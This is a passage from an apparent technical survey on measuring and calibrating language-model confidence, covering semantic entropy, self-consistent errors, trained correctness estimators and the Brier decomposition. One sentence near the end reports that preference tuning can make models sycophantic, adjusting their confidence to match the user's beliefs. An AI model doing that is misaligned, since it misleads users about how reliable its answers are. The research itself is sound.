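Counting exact wordings would give a tie between "Mary Shelley" and "Bram Stoker" at 30% each, so the user first has to group the replies by meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues explored it further in 2024. Two replies go in the same group if a second language model judges that each entails the other. "A woman wrote it" follows from "Mary Shelley wrote it", but not the other way round, so those two replies would go into different groups.

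If group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ replies, the simplest confidence is the share of the largest group:

$$c = \max_k \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here it is 6/10, or 0.60. Researchers call the practice of answering with the largest group self-consistency.

Semantic entropy, the measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses the shares of all the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \ln \frac{n_k}{n}$$

If ten replies fall into three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be zero if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A user who has the token probabilities can add up the likelihoods of the replies in each group instead of counting the replies.

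The two measures can rank questions differently. If six of ten replies agree, the frequency is 0.60 whether the other four all give the same answer or four different ones, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. Entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer. If the system had shown its user "Bram Stoker", the entropy would still be 0.90, although the share of replies agreeing with that answer is only 0.30.

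A frequency from a few samples is imprecise. If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, the standard error of its observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a model gives an answer with probability $p = 0.6$, the standard error of the answer's measured frequency is 15 percentage points with ten samples, 7 with fifty and 5 with a hundred. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time will appear in all ten samples about a third of the time, and the user will then read the model's confidence as 100%. Using the share of the largest group of matching answers as the confidence also biases the estimate upward. When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group averages 62% of ten samples and 56% of fifty.

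*On Calibration of Large Language Models* compares confidence with the model's ability to answer a question. By that measure, this method's average Brier score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.116 with five samples to 0.105 with ten and 0.096 with twenty. Going from five samples to twenty improved the score in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The part of the error that comes from sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. On that pattern, Qwen3-8B's score would still be about 0.09 with unlimited samples, so most of the error left at twenty samples does not come from sampling.

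### Averaging over chains of reasoning

For a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a letter straight away, repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 only estimates the probability that the softmax already gives exactly. The situation changes when the model reasons first. The probability of its final answer $a$ to question $x$ is then a sum over every chain of reasoning $r$ that it might have written:

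$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probability of the final answer is conditional on the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose that 60% of chains for a word problem conclude that the total is 42, 40% conclude that it is 48, and the model copies its conclusion into the answer with 99% probability. The token probability is then 99% for 42 on some runs and 99% for 48 on others. Summed over all chains, weighted by how likely each chain is, the probability of 42 is about 59%. There are far too many chains to compute this sum directly, but it can be estimated by sampling whole chains and counting their final answers.

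The share of answers in the largest group is the right quantity to measure, but it need not match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruct models reasoning step by step were underconfident on the school-level problems of GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level problems. Underconfidence arises because the share measures how often a single chain reaches the most common answer, while accuracy measures how often the answer chosen by vote is right. If 60% of chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, a vote among fifty chains is almost always right, yet its confidence is 60%.

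Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter was trained to produce the model's final answers immediately after a GSM8K question, before the model had worked through it. The models whose answers an adapter could predict well were also the well-calibrated ones. Measuring this predictability requires no correct answers, because the adapter's predictions are compared only with the model's own answers.

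Among base models that answered without reasoning, calibration depended little on model size or on whether the reply was a single word or a full sentence. The theory covers only models trained with cross-entropy loss, so it gives no reason to expect that agreement between a preference-tuned model's answers will equal its accuracy.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main objection to counting agreement is that tuning can remove the disagreement. In the ideal case from the discussion of temperature, tuning multiplies every logit by 2.5. If the base model splits its answers 70–30 between two candidates, the tuned model splits them 89–11. When each model is sampled ten times, the chance that all ten samples give the favoured answer is 3% for the base model and 32% for the tuned model, whether that answer is right or wrong.

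Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors with complete agreement between repeated answers. They took the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

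They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine instruct models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models.

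For four models, the researchers then built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only inconsistent errors and one with only self-consistent errors. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on both sets. The last column shows the result on the self-consistent set for a different method, which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True".

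| Model and test | Entropy, inconsistent errors | Entropy, self-consistent errors | "True" probability, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
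| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy separates inconsistent errors from right answers very well, but on self-consistent errors it does no better than guessing. Much of this follows from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if 15 samples agree, so its entropy in a further ten samples will be close to zero, while some right answers vary a little and look less certain. The other methods also did worse on these errors, including one that uses the model's hidden states, which is more informative because it shows that the evidence of a mistake is weak throughout the model, not just in its samples.

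The low sampling temperature also makes self-consistent errors look more common than they would at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives one of them a probability of 85% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, that probability rises to 97%, and the chance that 15 samples all give that answer rises from 9% to 63%. The experiment also doesn't show that preference tuning causes these errors, because the counts include no base models. Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

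Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, did compare base and instruct models. They looked for confident mistakes on questions that a model is able to answer, in three steps:

1. They kept the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the model answered correctly every time, in one greedy answer and five sampled ones.
2. They asked these questions again after a short introduction, either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
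3. They collected the new wrong answers and checked how many had a certainty above a threshold, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold, whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. Base models also made confident mistakes, but with lower certainty. With the school-project introduction, about 20% of wrong answers had a token probability of at least 0.5 in the base model Mistral-7B and at least 0.9 in its instruct version. This fits the view that tuning worsens a problem already present in the base model.

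Simhi and colleagues also tested how many of these errors a system would avoid by refusing to answer below the threshold. Using the diversity of repeated samples to decide when to refuse left more wrong answers than using token probability or an entropy measure.

Their experiment gives some support to the other form of the third view, which varies the prompt. Of the questions that a model got wrong after at least one of the two introductions, it got only 30% to 50% wrong after both. Changing the introduction can therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling from one prompt would miss. However, confident errors recur after both introductions more often than expected by chance. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 19%, compared with 7% for randomly chosen errors.

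### Semantic entropy in the tests of BaseCal

Tan, Yang and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a rival to BaseCal. They rescaled it to between 0 and 1 and computed its ECE. The table compares semantic entropy with the tuned model's mean token probability. WebQuestions is another set of short factual questions.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | Olmo2-7B, tokens | Olmo2-7B, entropy |
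|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.244 | 0.341 | 0.358 | 0.212 | 0.191 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.364 | 0.449 | 0.250 | 0.364 | 0.247 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.465 | 0.601 | 0.404 | 0.446 | 0.391 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.409 | 0.257 | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.313 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, sampling about ten extra generations per question appears to give a worse result than using the raw token probability. Across the table, entropy has the lower error in 9 of the 12 free-form comparisons and the higher error in all three MMLU comparisons.

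The comparison is unfair to semantic entropy, because a rescaled entropy does not estimate the probability that an answer is right. One way to rescale it is to divide by its maximum, which is $\ln 10$ for ten samples, and subtract the result from 1. If ten replies split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 and the rescaled confidence is 0.70, even though each answer has only half of the replies and the two can't both be right. If seven replies agree and the other three all differ, the rescaled confidence is only 0.59, although the leading answer has 70% of the replies. Such mismatches can raise ECE even when entropy ranks the answers well. A fairer test would first fit a curve from entropy to accuracy, as Hager and colleagues did for answer frequencies.

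A better scale would not remove all of the error. Lamb and colleagues measured the plain frequency for the same Llama model on TriviaQA, and its error before correction was 0.184, about the same as the token probability's.

On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Olmo2-7B's token probability rose with each stage of training after SFT, but the ECE of its rescaled entropy fell, from 0.258 after SFT to 0.197 after DPO and 0.191 after reinforcement learning. This weakens the objection that tuning ruins agreement as a measure of confidence. Perhaps the rescaled score was too low after SFT, and later training made the answers more uniform, which raised the score towards the model's accuracy. The published figures cannot confirm this, because ECE does not show whether a score is too high or too low.

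### Recovering the lost variety

The most direct remedy is to sample at a higher temperature. In the example of the 89–11 split, a temperature of 2.5 restores the base model's 70–30 split. Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature that had a similar effect on real data, but they needed labelled questions to find it, and the answers were short.

In longer text, a higher temperature flattens the choice between final answers and can also cause errors in the reasoning that leads to them. An exact correction would rescale the probabilities of whole texts, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts of twenty tokens. Software therefore rescales the probabilities for each token separately, which, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, generally produces a different distribution. Errors also accumulate over a chain of reasoning. If a higher temperature raised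 the chance of an error that ruins the final answer from 0.1% to 1% per token, the share of 200-token chains without such an error would fall from 82% to 13%. The answers would then disagree even on problems that the model normally solves easily.

One could also sample replies from the base model and count how many agree with the tuned model's answer. Base models are usually well calibrated on short answers grouped by meaning, and the grouping would remove BaseCal's sensitivity to wording. But this method requires many full generations from the base model, whereas BaseCal requires a single pass, and Tan, Yang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. It also has the same limits as BaseCal from using the base model as a reference.

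A user can also prompt the model to list several possible answers in one reply, with a probability for each. This takes only one generation and makes the model write down alternatives that it would almost never sample. However, the probabilities are stated confidences, which can be badly overconfident before correction. The model can also name alternatives without being in doubt, so the list itself is not evidence of uncertainty.

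Weighted voting keeps the samples but counts some more than others. In confidence-informed self-consistency, which Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model judges each of its own answers, and that confidence $w_i$ becomes the weight of the vote. In a simple version, the share of answer $a$ is

$$c(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, a_i = a} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If six of ten chains reach 48 with a weight of 0.5 each and four reach 42 with a weight of 0.9 each, the totals are 3.0 and 3.6, so 42 wins the vote with 55% of the total weight.

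Yeom and colleagues used this weighted vote on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With ten samples, their 8-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as a STaR-trained model with thirty. EpiCaR training, which had taught their model to judge its own solutions, also contributed to this reduction in samples. They aimed to improve accuracy rather than calibrate confidence. Weighting also cannot help with self-consistent errors, because when every sample gives the same answer, that answer's share is 100% whatever the weights are. The average weight would be more useful in that case, since the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true did better than entropy on these errors in seven of the eight rows of the earlier table.

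A second model adds information that the first one lacks. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of this difference must come from size, since the Llama model has five times as many parameters and is probably right more often. Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong, and a weak second model will disagree with many correct answers.

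Tan, Sun and colleagues note that sampling from both models takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question. They instead let the second model read the first model's answer once, and trained a small classifier on its hidden states to predict whether the answer was wrong. The final score mixes this prediction with that of a similar classifier on the first model:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

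Averaged over the four models and two datasets, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, even second models with 3 billion parameters raised it from 0.825 to 0.836 and 0.845, and Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the score ignored the first model's hidden states. Training the classifiers requires answers labelled right or wrong, whereas repeated sampling needs no labels.

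## Training a separate model to predict correctness

The classifiers that Tan, Sun and colleagues trained to catch self-consistent errors belong to the fourth view, in which predicting whether an answer is correct is a problem in its own right. The tuned model stays fixed, while a second model, the estimator, learns from graded answers. The damage that tuning did to the tuned model's own confidence then matters less, provided that some other feature of the question or answer correlates with correctness.

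Let $v_i$ stand for whatever the estimator reads about answer $i$, and $z_i$ for its grade, 1 or 0. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ z_i \log c(v_i) + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - c(v_i)) \big]$$

With enough data, the loss is lowest when $c(v)$ equals the proportion of right answers among all those with the same $v$. The estimator is then calibrated on data of that kind, whatever $v$ contains. How well it ranks answers does depend on $v$, and the designs differ most in what $v$ contains.

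### Reading only the question and the answer

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) presents APRICOT, a method that needs only text. Its estimator, DeBERTaV3, is a language model far smaller than the one being evaluated. It takes the question and the answer as input and outputs a confidence.

APRICOT does not train on individual grades. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar questions into clusters of at least three, and uses the tuned model's accuracy on a cluster as the target for every answer in it. If $C(i)$ is the cluster that contains question $i$, the loss for one answer is

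$$\Big( c(v_i) - \frac{1}{|C(i)|} \sum_{j \in C(i)} z_j \Big)^2$$

One cluster contained three questions about the number of fluid ounces in parts of an imperial pint. If the model got two of them right, all three answers would have a target of 0.67.

A target based on a cluster's accuracy depends on both how hard the topic is and whether the answer itself is right, because each answer counts towards that accuracy. In a cluster of three, a right answer adds one third to the target, so the estimator can learn something from the answer.

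Ulmer and colleagues trained the estimator on about 12,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The table compares APRICOT with the model's own length-normalised probability for its answer. The first column of figures shows the Brier score when every answer's confidence is set to the model's overall accuracy.

| Model and test | Brier, constant | Brier, probability | Brier, APRICOT | ECE, APRICOT | AUROC, probability | AUROC, APRICOT |
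|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna-7B, CoQA | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

APRICOT ranks answers better in every row, though for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA its Brier score is barely better than that of a constant confidence. The table omits the ECE of the other methods because some of the published figures conflict. When Vicuna rated its confidence on CoQA in words, from "very low" to "very high", the reported ECE was 0.00 and the Brier score 0.45. With an ECE of zero, the Brier score cannot be far above 0.25, so the two figures cannot come from the same answers.

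Training on individual grades instead of cluster accuracies gave a similar AUROC in three of the four cases but a higher ECE, 0.13 to 0.16. The comparison is biased towards cluster accuracies, because the version trained on individual grades gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. With that weighting, an estimator that had learned nothing would predict 50%, even though GPT-3.5 gets 85% of TriviaQA right. The weighting cannot explain the difference in ECE on CoQA, where right and wrong answers are nearly balanced.

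A separate test was less favourable to APRICOT's ranking of answers. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) compared APRICOT with raw model probabilities under four styles of prompt. APRICOT had the lower ECE under all four, for example 0.111 against 0.445. Its AUROC was lower under two prompts (0.61 and 0.63 against 0.70 and 0.71), about equal under the third and higher under the fourth.

### Reading responses to altered prompts

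An estimator can also take its evidence from the third view and use labels to decide how much each piece of it counts. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, collect five responses under each of five conditions:

- the original prompt with different sampling methods
- a paraphrase, made by translating the text into French and back
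- the same text with some sentences in a different order
- the same text with one sentence repeated
- the same text without common words such as "the"

For each condition, the method counts the different meanings among the responses and measures how much their wording overlaps. For responses of two or more sentences, it also checks whether one part contradicts another. A logistic regression turns these features, $f$, into a confidence, $c = \sigma(w \cdot f + b)$.

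The weights were fitted on 1,000 graded answers per model and dataset. The table compares the result with semantic entropy and with the average of five stated confidences.

| Model and test | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, regression | ECE, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
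| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, SQuAD | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SQuAD | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, SQuAD | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

According to the fitted weights, the most useful feature on TriviaQA for every model was the overlap between responses to the unchanged prompt, which is ordinary agreement between samples. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage, it was the overlap after reordering the sentences. The labels are therefore useful both for setting a scale and for identifying the kind of instability that goes with errors on a given task.

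With 250 graded answers instead of 1,000, AUROC fell by at most 0.07 on the question-answering tests. A bigger drawback is that the method needs about 25 generations for every new question. The rival methods still performed worse when given the same number of generations. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) also feeds existing uncertainty measures into a logistic regression or a random forest, and reports competitive results even without the compute-heavy measures that compare meanings. Its method needs a new classifier for each dataset.

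### Borrowing the confidence of an unrelated model

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) takes the answer from one model and the confidence from another. GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question, and Llama 2, an open base model with 70 billion parameters, answers the same question separately. The probability that Llama 2 gives to its own answer serves as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even if the two answers differ. The method involves no training or labels.

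They also mix this number with the confidence that GPT-4 states:

$$c = (1-\alpha)\, c_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\, c_{\text{Llama 2}}$$

The table gives the average AUROC over 12 question sets.

| Answering model | Stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama 2's confidence helps predict whether GPT-4's answers are correct because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation between the two models' correctness was 0.39. A smaller Llama 2, with a correlation of 0.19, was a worse substitute.

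Much of the mixture's benefit comes from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions and used only eight different values. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, Llama 2 does little except order the answers GPT-4 rated equally, yet this captured 87% of the mixture's gain in AUROC.

However, Llama 2's confidence is on the wrong scale for GPT-4's answers. Llama 2 gets about 59% of these questions right and GPT-4 about 74%, so if Llama 2 were perfectly calibrated on its own answers, its confidence would be about 15 points too low, on average, for GPT-4's. Correcting this requires labels and a fitted curve. DACA also used small models from other families for GPT-4o, but it used them to set a temperature, which only partly avoided the problem.

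### Reading hidden states

A user who has the tuned model's weights can train the estimator on its internal states. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare three ways to do this for LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, in base and chat versions:

1. A probe leaves the model as it is and trains a small network on the last layer's hidden state after the model has read the question and the proposed answer.
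2. A LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights used in adapter ensembles, is trained together with such a network, so that the hidden states themselves can change.
3. An adapter with a prompt asks whether the answer is correct and trains the model to reply with one of two tokens, whose probabilities give the confidence.

The adapter is active only while the model scores an answer. With the adapter off, the tuned model writes exactly what it wrote before.

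Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested the estimators on MMLU, with and without the answer options. On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat stated confidence and other untrained methods. On open questions, good results required an adapter, and the adapter with a prompt did best. Repeated sampling could be well calibrated on these questions, but it separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly.

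Training on 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler methods and was nearly as useful as training on 20,000. There was little further gain after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, so an adapter trained on right-or-wrong labels can evidently become overconfident too. The penalty raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.716.

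### Learning from the graded records of many models

An estimator that needs only text can learn from the answers of many models at once. For *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) collected answers from eight instruct models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The answers to MMLU questions averaged about 200 tokens. A judge model with access to the correct answers graded the models' answers.

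The estimator is Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter. It takes as input the question, the name of the model that answered and the full response, and is trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the response is correct. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes". Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared this general estimator with specific ones, each trained on about 10,000 answers from a single model. The general estimator's training data included no answers from the last two models in the table.

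| Answering model | ECE, specific | ECE, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Both kinds of estimator are well calibrated. The general one usually ranks answers better, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825 across the eight models in its training data. But it also learned from eight times as many graded answers as each specific estimator, so its advantage may come from having more data rather than more varied data. The distinction matters little to a user who already has such graded answers.

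A small estimator can predict whether a much larger model's answers are correct. On Llama-3-70B's answers, the general estimator had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.849. When Llama-3-70B evaluated its own answers without training, its ECE was 0.200 and its AUROC was 0.584.

The estimator seems to work mainly by checking answers against the knowledge already in Qwen3-8B, and much less by using learned patterns in which model is weak at what. In a version that read only the question, the chosen option and the model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. On questions where the estimator lacks relevant knowledge, it would have to rely on those patterns and on how answers are phrased.

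Users who cannot train an estimator can put graded examples into a prompt instead. For each new answer, Xiao, Patil and colleagues retrieved the five most similar graded answers and prompted Qwen3-32B with them to give its confidence that the new answer was correct. For Gemma-3-27B's answers on MMLU, this lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119 and raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. The examples did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

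### Whether a model judges its own answers best

Kadavath and colleagues had suggested that language models are best at evaluating their own answers. If so, a separate estimator would be at a disadvantage. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested this by training two models of similar size to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct. The judge read only the question in one condition and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

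| Answers from | Judge | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen judges both models' answers better than Llama does, including Llama's own answers after reading them. Qwen is also more accurate on MMLU, at 83.5% against 78.3%. In another test, five smaller models judged their own and one another's answers without training, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, including itself. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did.

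Differences in ability could still hide a small advantage for self-judgement. Comparing the average of the two self-judgements in a pair with the average of the two cross-judgements cancels out those differences. In the three pairs of models tested on the question alone, self-judgement is ahead by about 0.01, which could be chance. In the two pairs tested with the answer included, it is behind by about 0.015. A plausible reason for this deficit is that a model tends to accept its own wrong answer on rereading, while another model has different misconceptions. In practice, the most capable judge available is the best choice, whether or not it wrote the answer.

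### Question difficulty, grading errors and model updates

An estimator may learn which questions are hard and ignore the answer. Llama 2's confidence, when used in place of GPT-4's, has this problem because it stays the same whatever GPT-4 replies. Trained estimators partly have it too. When Ulmer and colleagues removed the answer from APRICOT's input, its AUROC for Vicuna fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.70 on CoQA. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA it hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, so there the estimator relied on little more than the question.

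Kapoor and colleagues tested the objection that the estimator learns only how difficult questions are. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the estimator could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as a probe, but much worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. Knowing a question's difficulty helps in deciding when to call in a human expert, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

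Errors in grading pass directly into the confidence. If the grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, an estimator that fits the grades perfectly will give an answer with a true probability $p$ of being right a confidence of

$$c = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets a predicted probability of 27%, and one with a 95% chance gets 91%. A test that uses the same grader will give an ECE of zero.

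Automatic grading by word overlap can mark a wrong answer as right. Ulmer and colleagues and Pedapati and colleagues accept an answer if its overlap with the reference answer exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference answer is "the Battle of Hastings", "The Battle of Waterloo" scores 0.75 and would be accepted. For summaries, Pedapati and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4 as the grader, and the AUROC of their method rose by 0.04 to 0.07. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model as the grader and checked it against human grading.

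An estimator can also go out of date when a provider updates the model behind an API. Vicuna answers 58% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answers 85%. If GPT-3.5 replaced Vicuna, an estimator that had learned only how often Vicuna fails on each kind of question would give confidence estimates that were 27 points too low on average.

Tests of transfer between models suggest that an estimator often still ranks answers well when the underlying model changes. On TriviaQA, the regression that Pedapati and colleagues fitted to Llama's answers had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, close to the 0.96 of the regression fitted to GPT-4's answers. They did not report calibration after transfer, although a change in accuracy would harm calibration most. The general estimator's ECE stayed below 0.03 on both models absent from its training data, which is better evidence that calibration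 can transfer. Neither experiment followed a single API model through successive updates. A cautious user would keep grading a small sample of new answers and refit a correction curve to the estimator's output when it no longer matches the grades.

### What an API returns

Estimators that read only text are most valuable when the provider hides token probabilities. Providers' policies on this have changed quickly. Shrivastava and colleagues reported in November 2023 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude-v1.3 returned token probabilities. By January 2024, OpenAI had announced access to them, and Ulmer and colleagues could use GPT-3.5's in their comparison. They noted that most closed models still did not offer token probabilities and that a provider might withdraw access again for security reasons. Users therefore need to check access for each model and version.

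A separate estimator can help even when the model's probabilities are available. On CoQA, GPT-3.5's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70, while APRICOT reached 0.81 without using them. Fitting a calibration curve to those probabilities would not have closed the gap. When a model reasons before answering, an estimator can also use the reasoning as input.

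## Whether better calibration also separates right answers from wrong ones

If preference tuning distorted only the scale of a model's confidence, temperature scaling or a fitted curve can correct it completely. If tuning also changed the ranking of answers by confidence, so that some wrong answers now rank above right ones, the repair requires information from the base model, other samples or a trained estimator.

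Preference tuning could plausibly damage the scale of a model's confidence or the order in which confidence ranks its answers. Multiplying every logit by the same factor would leave most of that order intact, but sycophancy would disrupt it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. Such a model may be more confident in a wrong answer that the user favours than in a right one that the user doubts.

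ECE does not distinguish between the two kinds of damage. Like the earlier model that gives every option 25%, a model that always reports its average accuracy has an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and any confidence threshold keeps either all of its answers or none.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both qualities, and it can be split to show each of them. Group the $N$ answers by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the accuracy over all answers. Then

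$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so a correction that leaves the answers unchanged doesn't affect it.

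Suppose two models each get 120 of 200 answers right. Model 1 gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model 2 gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 of them right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.45 and gets 35 of them right.

| | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
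| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0625 | 0.240 | 0.1875 | 0.76 |

Both models are overconfident by 10 points throughout. A perfect correction curve would lower each Brier score by 0.010, so the scores would still differ by 0.0625.

### Which repairs can change the order

A strictly increasing curve $g$ never changes AUROC, because AUROC depends only on comparisons of $c$ between right and wrong answers, and $g$ preserves them. For any two answers, $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, and $g(c_i) = g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i = c_j$.

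The proof covers Platt scaling with a positive slope, beta calibration with positive $a$ and $b$, and a temperature applied to a stated confidence. A negative Platt slope reverses the order, so an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55.

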